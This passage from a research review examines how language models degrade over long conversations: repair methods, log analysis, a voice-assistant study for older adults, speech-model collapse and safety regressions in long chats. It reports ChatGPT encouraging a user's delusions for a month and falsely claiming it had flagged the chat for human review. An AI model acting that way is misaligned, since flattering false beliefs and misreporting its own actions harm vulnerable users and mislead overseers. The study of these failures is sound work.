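A fixed reminder adds only a few tokens. Specific corrections need a measure of the behaviour and a second model to monitor the conversation, though for some instructions a short program can replace the second model. If the Lisbon user has asked for five sentences at most, the software can count them and add "Your last reply had nine sentences; the limit is five" before the next reply. The main risk is a bad reference point, because a monitor that treats the first replies as correct will preserve any faults in them.

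### Compaction and external memory

Compaction and external memory become necessary once a session outgrows the context window. They are much less useful when the facts are still in the context.

In Liu and colleagues' sharded conversations, where GPT-4o-mini still had access to every fact, a summary recovered only about 3% of the gap and the memory system Mem0 about 9%. Compaction also did not reliably remove drift in Ding and colleagues' coding sessions.

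The benefit may be larger in long role-play, where models do lose details of a character. Leins and colleagues cite a 2026 system by Deng and colleagues that keeps different kinds of knowledge about a character in separate memories and, after a failure, looks up what is missing. The system made characters substantially more stable in long stories.

Compaction needs an extra model call and discards detail. ERGO's rewriting starts from the user's messages alone, but a summary of both sides can carry forward the model's wrong guess, which the model cannot check once the original text is gone. Memory systems can also retrieve outdated facts. A tester can look for such damage by asking about each early requirement just before and just after a compaction, in separate copies of the conversation, and checking that both answers include the requirement, such as the steep streets.

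### Training on whole conversations

Most training material consists of single exchanges. *TurnWise* (2026) reports that adding even a small number of synthetic conversations narrows the gap with single-message performance by up to 12%. The researchers tested open-ended chat, comparing each reply with a strong model's reply to an equivalent single message. Methods that target the gap directly produce larger gains.

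#### Rewards for answering and for waiting

RLAAR, the 2025 method by Li and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) and rewards a model for abstaining while facts are missing. Early in training, the model rarely reaches a correct final answer in a long conversation, so it would get almost no reward to learn from. RLAAR therefore begins with complete problems, then moves to problems split into two pieces, then three, up to five. It moves to the next level when the average reward reaches 80% of its level on complete problems. Qwen3-1.7B kept 71.9% of its single-message performance with these steps and 63.2% without them. Raising the threshold to 100% increased the training needed to get through the levels from 90 rounds to over 1,000.

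Across four tasks, RLAAR recovered an average of 28% of the gap for Qwen3-1.7B, 33% for Qwen3-8B and 50% for Qwen2.5-7B. The paper's figures look more impressive because they are percentages of single-message performance. Qwen3-8B, for example, rose from 62.6% to 75.1%, which closed a third of the gap. The typical failure is abstaining too much.

CollabLLM (Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to ask for what it needs. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on sharded tasks with Llama 3.1 8B. It used fewer tokens but did not raise the scores, which went from 44.3 to 43.3 on maths and from 22.3 to 21.4 on code. The test is weak evidence about how CollabLLM would do with people who leave things out, because the simulated user keeps supplying facts whether or not the model asks, so good questions get little credit. The test was also run by the developers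 of a competing method.

#### Single-message answers as a guide

The competing method, RLSTA, addresses replies that stick to earlier mistakes. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o classify failed conversations whose tasks the model could usually solve when given in a single message. GPT-4o traced 70 to 90% of the failures to earlier replies. A language model's diagnosis is weaker evidence than the result of editing the history, but this one is consistent with the edits that fixed many failed conversations.

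RLSTA trains only on conversations in which the model does worse than it would with all the facts in one message. The reward for a final answer is

reward = 1 if correct, otherwise 0, + α × (typical probability of each token, given all the facts in one message)

The original, untrained model supplies the probability. A reply gets a higher reward if the original model would be more likely to write it without the misleading history. Correctness still counts most because the weight α is small: one divided by the number of replies that the model tries for each conversation.

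RLSTA raised Qwen2.5-7B's maths score from 63.8 to 85.7. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same kind of conversation reached 80.3, so most of the gain came from training on conversations. The researchers also tested users who first give a complete but wrong set of facts and then correct them one by one. A model can't handle this by abstaining, because nothing at the start shows that the facts are wrong. On this test, RLSTA raised the score from 66.9 to 82.2, slightly below the 83.6 reached by ordinary reinforcement learning. RLSTA worked about as well without a program to check the answers, so it could be usable for tasks that have no single correct answer.

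*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026, led by a different Chen) also uses the model as its own teacher. Its method, FiC, first trains the model to imitate example conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for a missing fact, then answers once it has everything. Two copies of the model then process the same final answer. One copy, the teacher, reads all the facts in one list, and the other, the student, reads them in a conversation that contains its own earlier replies. Training brings the student's probability for each token of the answer closer to the teacher's.

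The table shows results for 103 maths problems, each run ten times. The researchers calculate the share with the same formula, using the list score as the single-message score.

| Model | List of facts | Conversation before | Conversation after | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 76% |
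| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 82% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 75% |

Teaching Llama 3.1 8B to wait and ask raised its score only to 55.6, closing 41% of the gap. Adding the second stage raised the score to 60.0 with prepared replies in the history, and to 71.7 with the student's own replies. The model apparently has to practise answering after histories that contain its own replies.

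FiC training reduced the share of conversations in which Llama 3.1 8B never attempted an answer, even after receiving every fact, from 22.2% to 3.3%, so it did not simply make the model more hesitant. The trained model also coped with users who gave false values and corrected them later, scoring 69.5% compared with 71.0% on the same 20 problems with an ordinary user.

The smallest model improved in conversation, but its score with the full list fell from 60.2 to 52.6, so users who send everything at once would get worse answers. Extending FiC to database queries and Actions took between 45 and 201 further examples and at most six hours on one GPU per model. Conversation scores rose sharply on these tasks too, but part of that gain came from learning the required answer format. Phi-4 reached 89.0 on Actions in conversation, although it had scored only 67.3 with the full list before training.

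#### Why an instruction to wait is not enough

Adding a line to the system prompt did not bring the same benefit. Chen, Wu and Leskovec tried four versions on the same five models, and each lowered the average score from 51.7. A rule to wait for all the facts brought it to about 49, as did a label on each reply marking whether the model was ready. A separate check before each answer brought it to 38 when GPT-4o-mini did the checking and to 33 when the models checked their own answers. Llama 3.1 8B fell to 4.4 when it had to approve its own attempts.

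The rule helped the two largest models, raising Phi-4 from 61.2 to 67.9. The other models probably kept waiting after they had all the facts, which the test's stopping rule penalizes heavily.

### How far the shares compare

The next table compares the shares. Those that use FULL as the reference are slightly lower than they would be with CONCAT. For GPT-4o, for example, the final recap's share is 52% with FULL and 55% with CONCAT.

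| Repair | Models | Tasks | Reference | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary or Mem0 | GPT-4o-mini | Four pass/fail tasks | FULL | 3%, 9% |
| Snowball | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini | Four pass/fail tasks | FULL | 18%, 31% |
| Final recap | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini | Four pass/fail tasks | FULL | 52%, 44% |
| Mediator | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Four pass/fail tasks | FULL | 57–62% |
| ERGO | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini | Five tasks | CONCAT | 87%, 93% (probably too high) |
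| RLAAR | Three models of 1.7B to 8B | Four pass/fail tasks | CONCAT | 28–50% |
| FiC | Five models of 3B to 14B | Maths | CONCAT | 75–100% |

The order of the rows is not a ranking. FiC's shares come from maths alone, the subject it trained on, while RLAAR's average includes two tasks absent from its training. On maths with Qwen2.5-7B, which both studies tested, RLAAR ended at 79.2 and FiC at 78.7, so FiC's apparent advantage disappears. None of the training studies includes a model with more than 14 billion weights, so the gap may be easier or harder to close in the leading models of late 2026, which only their developers can retrain.

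### Matching the repair to the cause

Whether the repair addresses the fault in the tester's own system matters more than the average share. The table starts from the result of a control experiment.

| What the test shows | What to try first | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded input lacks the necessary sentence | Correct the software, summary or memory that lost it | Every early requirement reaches the model |
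| Padding control: relevant facts plus filler score as badly as the real session | Remove irrelevant text, or compact it and put the requirements next to the request | The summary has not dropped a requirement |
| History edit: the mistake becomes rare when neutral text replaces the earlier replies | A new chat with the user's requirements, a learned history filter, or training like RLSTA or FiC | The user does not need the deleted drafts, and no outside action has vanished from the record |
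| Single-message control: the model fails on FULL | A stronger model or a suitable tool | The new system passes FULL before any test in conversation |
| Single-message control: FULL succeeds and CONCAT fails | A clearer restatement of the request, by the user or a mediator | The restatement has not changed the meaning |
| Single-message control: both succeed and the conversation fails | A recap when the user asks for a complete result, then the history edit to find out more | The gain is larger than from simply asking for another attempt |
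| The user never supplied a necessary fact | A question about that fact | The model answers once it has the fact |
| The facts are right but the role or format slips | A short correction of the specific behaviour | The effect lasts beyond the next reply |
| Choices carry new evidence but recommendations stay flat | Bayesian teaching, if the developer can train the model | Users with unusual tastes benefit too |

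Several rows can apply to the same session. If the padding control accounts for 6 of 30 lost points and the history edit for 15, the history is the better place to start. The two effects may overlap, so they won't necessarily add up to 21.

A developer should also test the repair on conversations that were already going well, since replacing the earlier replies can make some of them worse. It is safer to apply the repair only after a sign of trouble, such as a failed check or a user complaint.

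## Checking sessions with real users and voice systems

A repair that works on sharded maths problems may do little for people who talk about their health, change the subject or give up halfway. Logs of real sessions can show whether it helps them. But nobody has written down what these users wanted, and each user decides when the session ends, so a decline in the model's performance is harder to measure than in a test.

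### Looking for decline in logs

Sessions differ in length, so a tester first puts them on a common scale. In a session with n replies, the position of reply i is

position = (i − 1) ÷ (n − 1)

The first reply is at 0% and the last at 100%. The analysis then has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of sessions, including very short ones, and note how each one ended.
2. Label each reply as good or bad by written rules. The labeller reads the conversation up to that reply and nothing after it, because a later complaint could influence the label.
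3. Divide each session into tenths, calculate the share of bad replies in each tenth, and average these shares over the sessions. This stops one 300-turn session from outweighing thirty short ones.
4. Estimate the margin of error by resampling users rather than replies, since one person's sessions often go wrong in similar ways.

The halfway point is turn 5 of a ten-turn session but turn 150 of a 300-turn session. A fault that always starts at turn 20 will therefore appear in different tenths depending on session length, which hides the pattern. Plotting the same labels by turn number as well would reveal it.

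Late requests may also be harder than early ones. To check this, the tester can combine everything a user had asked for by a late turn into a single message, send it to the same model and compare the reply with the one the model gave at that turn.

### When users leave early

People who get bad replies tend to leave, so the averages for later turns leave out their sessions. In an invented example, 100 people each start a session, 60 with an easy task and 40 with a hard one. 35 of the 40 people with hard tasks have given up by turn 25.

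| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open at turn 5 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Bad replies at turn 5 | 6 (10%) | 12 (30%) | 18% |
| Open at turn 25 | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Bad replies at turn 25 | 9 (15%) | 2 (40%) | 17% |
| Bad replies at turn 25 if nobody had left | 9 (15%) | 16 (40%) | 25% |

The replies got worse in both groups, but the overall rate in the log fell from 18% to 17%. If everyone had stayed, it would have risen to 25%.

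People leaving can also make performance seem to decline when it hasn't. Suppose the rates stay at 10% for easy tasks and 30% for hard ones, but 50 of the people with easy tasks get what they need and leave before turn 25. The overall rate then rises from 18% to 26% only because hard tasks make up more of the remaining sessions.

Dividing sessions into tenths can make replies seem to get worse over time even when all the tasks are equally hard. If every reply has a one-in-ten chance of being bad and users leave as soon as they get a bad one, every bad reply is the last in its session. A chart by tenths then shows no bad replies until the final tenth, while a chart by turn number shows that a steady 10% of replies are bad.

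The simplest correction is to compare each session with itself. In the table, the 65 sessions that reached turn 25 had about 12% bad replies at turn 5 and 17% at turn 25, so the decline becomes visible. Another method gives extra weight to sessions that resemble the missing ones:

weight = 1 ÷ share of similar sessions still open

Only 5 of the 40 hard sessions are still open, so each is given a weight of 8. Their 2 bad replies therefore count as 16, and adding the 9 bad replies from the easy tasks gives the correct rate of 25 out of 100. This weighting works only if the five people who stayed got replies like those the other 35 would have got.

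A company that can run an experiment can do better by randomly assigning new sessions to the old or the repaired system and comparing how many users in each group got what they needed, with users who left still counted in their group.

### A voice assistant for older adults

*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) applied the method of tenths to real conversations. In this Cornell Tech study, 80 people aged 65 to 80 talked to a voice assistant called ARC over three days. They completed 473 sessions, which averaged six minutes and 19.4 turns. Each user message and each ARC reply counted as a turn, so ARC replied about ten times per session. ARC ran on a GPT-4o speech model from December 2024, which was nearly two years old when the study was published.

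Each of the six kinds of session had a goal and a list of things ARC had to do. GPT-5.4-mini, a language model, labelled a reply as drift if the reply departed from that plan, for example by giving advice in a session meant only for assessment. It found drift in 160 of the 449 sessions analysed and in 10.5% of all replies. The last column of the table gives the estimated share of required assessment or therapy components, such as helping the person make an action plan, that ARC delivered.

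| Session | Replies that drifted | Highest rate in any tenth | Required components delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical wellness | 24.4% | 38% | 54.1% |
| Memory and thinking check-in | 11.5% | 30% | 92.2% |
| Memory and thinking skills | 11.4% | 24% | 80.4% |
| Mental health check-in | 7.9% | 20% | 90.9% |
| Social wellness | 5.2% | 11% or less | 59.0% |
| Exploring your past | 2.0% | 6% or less | 85.5% |

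In the physical-wellness sessions, drift rose from 3% of replies in the first tenth of a session to 38% (95% confidence interval 25 to 50%) at 60 to 70% of the way through. These sessions had about ten replies each, so each tenth contains roughly one reply per session.

The subject of the sessions probably contributed to the rise, since length alone is unlikely to explain it. The social-wellness sessions were nearly as long and followed the same plan, from goals through reflection to action, but had far less drift. In 49 of the 65 episodes of drift in physical-wellness sessions, ARC overstepped the limits of its role, which may be easier to do when the conversation is about someone's body than about their friends.

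The timing is uncertain because the labels are weak. In 12 sessions that people also labelled, GPT-5.4-mini caught only 15 of 30 drifting replies, though it raised no false alarms. If it catches more drift late in a session than early, the measured rate can rise even when the true rate is constant. For example, if the true rate were 20% throughout and the model caught 30% of early cases and 70% of late ones, the measured rate would rise from 6% to 14%. Viranda and colleagues call the drift results exploratory and did not test the change over time statistically.

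Viranda and colleagues consider incomplete delivery a larger problem than drift. In the social-wellness sessions, ARC seldom drifted from the plan but left out about 41% of the required components. A test that only checks for bad replies would have missed these omissions, because each reply can be sensible even if the session never reaches the action plan. The labels for missing components also agreed better with human judgement than the labels for drift did. They suggest keeping an explicit record of completed and remaining steps.

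Users' ratings would not have revealed the gaps either. Participants rated ARC's usefulness between 3.6 and 3.9 out of 5, depending on the day. The true rates of drift and omission may also be higher, because the study left out many of the people most likely to have had a bad experience. Of the 98 who enrolled, it analysed only the 80 who completed all three days, and it counted a session as valid only if it had at least eight messages.

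### Speech models over ten minutes

ARC waited for a three-second silence before it answered. **Full-duplex** speech models listen and speak at the same time, so they can react to an interruption as it happens. They also process audio continuously, so their input grows even during silence.

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four such models in October 2026. Each model had 90 conversations of up to ten minutes with a simulated user. If the model did not start answering within three seconds, the user rephrased the question. The session ended after three timeouts in a row. A language model scored what the speech model said from 1 to 5, and a speech recogniser checked whether the audio matched the model's intended text.

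The table compares the first minute with the last.

| Model | Timeouts | Sessions ended early | Quality of what it said | Words that came out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 2.7% → 92.6% | 96.7% | 4.8 → 2.0 | 2.5% → 6.4% (ninth minute) |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 7.8% → 75.8% | 66.7% | 4.8 → 4.3 | 2.4% → 15.5% |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 0.4% → 36.2% | 30.0% | 4.6 → 1.0 | 10.1% → 98.7% |
| PersonaPlex | 0% → 29.9% | 18.9% | 4.9 → 1.1 | 5.8% → 97.9% |

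Moshi mainly stopped answering. Its timeout rate was 12.7% in the eighth minute and 70.2% in the ninth, so an eight-minute test would have missed the collapse. MiniCPM-o slowed down before it fell silent, and its typical delay grew from 0.4 to 1.9 seconds. PersonaPlex and Raon-SpeechChat usually kept talking, but by the end they produced nonsense in a voice that no longer resembled their original one. PersonaPlex got worse gradually, while most of Raon-SpeechChat's decline came in the last two or three minutes.

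MiniCPM-o's quality score is a real example of departures hiding a decline. It stayed above 4 because only 30 of the 90 sessions were still running in the last minute, and the score doesn't account for silence. Giving the 60 ended sessions the lowest score, 1, would lower the average to 2.1.

#### What causes the collapse

To find the cause, Kim and colleagues removed old material from the context of three of the models, keeping the opening instructions and about the last ten seconds of conversation. They left out Moshi because it has the same basic design as PersonaPlex. Removing the old material raised quality scores for minutes 8 to 10 from 1.3 to 4.3 for PersonaPlex and from 1.6 to 3.8 for Raon-SpeechChat, and none of MiniCPM-o's sessions ended early. Accumulated context therefore causes much of the damage, whereas length seemed to be a minor factor in the text chats of a few thousand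 tokens.

But MiniCPM-o still missed 30.5% of its turns to speak, and its delays were even longer than before. Kim and colleagues suspect that a disturbance also builds up in the model's internal states. The disturbance could remain after the deletion because the model computes each new state partly from the ones just before it.

#### A repair and its cost

Deleting everything older than ten seconds also deletes what the user said, so the researchers developed a two-part repair. The first part uses the model as its own teacher. One copy talks in segments of about two minutes and starts each segment afresh with a summary of the conversation so far. A second copy reads the whole ten-minute conversation without a break and learns to predict what the first copy would do. The second part keeps the last ten seconds in full and compresses each earlier second or so into a single token.

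Training alone helped for ten minutes, the length of the training conversations, and then failed. By minutes 18 to 20, quality had fallen to about 1 in both Raon-SpeechChat and MiniCPM-o. With both training and compression, Raon-SpeechChat scored 3.3, MiniCPM-o 4.6 and PersonaPlex 3.5. The MiniCPM-o score again covers only sessions still running, and 76.7% had ended by then, compared with 64.4% under training alone.

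Compression also made MiniCPM-o worse at recalling facts from earlier in a session. Kim and colleagues told each model a fact and asked about it after ten minutes of silence. MiniCPM-o's recall fell from 87% without the repair to 46% with it, while Raon-SpeechChat's stayed at 11% and PersonaPlex's rose from 0% to 7%. A Lisbon traveller who plans her trip by voice might get clear, prompt answers from a repaired model that no longer take into account her earlier request to avoid steep streets.

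These open models talked to a simulated user who never interrupts. The main findings largely held when GPT-Live-1, OpenAI's full-duplex model, played a user who did interrupt, but the study did not test GPT-Live-1 itself for decline. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that model's safety scores by subject, such as 0.96 for self-harm on difficult requests from real users, but not by session length.

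### Safeguards in very long chats

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long interactions. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a new set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to make a model fail. OpenAI estimates that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in them. Even experts find such replies hard to judge, and the clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time.

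OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports a 50% improvement for suicide and self-harm and a 16% improvement for threats to other people. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% safe replies, or from 60% to 90%.

The most informative test comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (August 2026), a safety report on an update to ChatGPT. In long conversations, a simulated user reacted to the model's replies and tried to draw out unsafe ones. OpenAI scored every reply, not only the last. The table shows the share of replies that did not break OpenAI's rules on self-harm.

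| Model | Long simulated conversations | Fixed difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.816 | 0.846 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May version | 0.852 | 0.875 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | 0.967 | 0.937 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | 0.901 | 0.934 |

The share of unsafe replies barely changed on the fixed prompts between June and August, but it tripled in the long conversations, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI calls this a statistically significant regression. It saw no increase in bad replies when it tested the model with real users, and said it would investigate the difference. The simulated users were deliberately hostile, so the failures they provoke may be too rare to detect in ordinary traffic.

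A score per reply can also make a long conversation look safer than it is. If each reply fails independently, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in a conversation of 20 is

1 − 0.967²⁰ ≈ 49% for the June model

1 − 0.901²⁰ ≈ 88% for the August model

In practice, failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures. Reporting the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply would show by how much.

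OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in severe cases where the danger comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request. This is encouraging, but the broader context isn't necessarily a long session.

#### Allan Brooks's month with ChatGPT

The best-documented failure in a very long exchange involved Allan Brooks, who in May 2025 came to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. ChatGPT encouraged these beliefs for nearly a month. With Brooks's permission, Adler (2025) analysed the transcripts, which contain more than a million words, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*.

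When Brooks realized what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It replied that it was escalating the matter, and a few hours later it said the conversation had been marked for human review. Both claims were false, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could neither start such a review nor see whether an automatic system had flagged the chat. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which first replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered.

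Adler also found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. This suggests that automatic checks could have caught the problem well before the end of the month, though it doesn't show whether anyone at the company saw such flags at the time.

One extreme case can't show how common such failures are, or that length caused this one. ChatGPT adapted to Brooks's mistaken beliefs throughout the conversation. The case does show that the usual assumption about which users leave can be wrong. Brooks stayed because the replies were exciting, and users like him make late turns look worse in a log, while frustrated users who leave make them look better. Dividing a record this long into tenths is also too coarse, since each tenth would contain 100,000 words.

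### What a release decision should require

A company deciding whether to release a model, or a customer deciding whether to use one, should first ask how long the test sessions were. Test sessions should run at least as long as the service allows real ones to run. Kim and colleagues' repair shows why good results at ten minutes can't replace results at twenty. If the service sets no limit, the tester can cover the length that 99% of real sessions stay within, but this leaves out sessions like Brooks's, which should be tested separately unless the service introduces a limit.

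If n independent long sessions produce no serious failure, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Ruling out a rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 sessions without a failure. A company with a million long sessions a day would need a much stricter limit for dangerous failures, since a 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures a day.

Results should include the spread across sessions as well as the average. In the ARC study, 10.5% of replies drifted, but 64% of sessions had no detected drift. The other 36% averaged almost three drifting replies each. A release report should give the share of sessions with at least one serious failure, the results for the worst tenth of sessions, and the number of sessions still running at each point. It should count sessions that ended early as outcomes instead of dropping them.

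The test also has to include the noise expected in real use. For text, this means digressions, typing errors and changes of mind. Voice tests should also include background sound, long pauses and people talking over the system. Results from simulated users need checking against a sample of real sessions, as OpenAI's conflicting results for GPT-5.6 Sol show.

Finally, the service needs a rule for when to reset or end a session. The rule should specify a measurable trigger, such as three unanswered turns or repeated safety flags, and the action that follows. A voice assistant that stops answering can restart with a summary. For a user in distress, a plain restart could erase the warning signs, so the new session has to carry them over. OpenAI now does something similar between chats, using short safety summaries that scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in its own tests. If the rule involves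 a human reviewer, the model should mention a review only when the software has requested one.

The rule also needs testing. Running the same long sessions with and without it shows how many failures it prevents and how many good conversations it interrupts.
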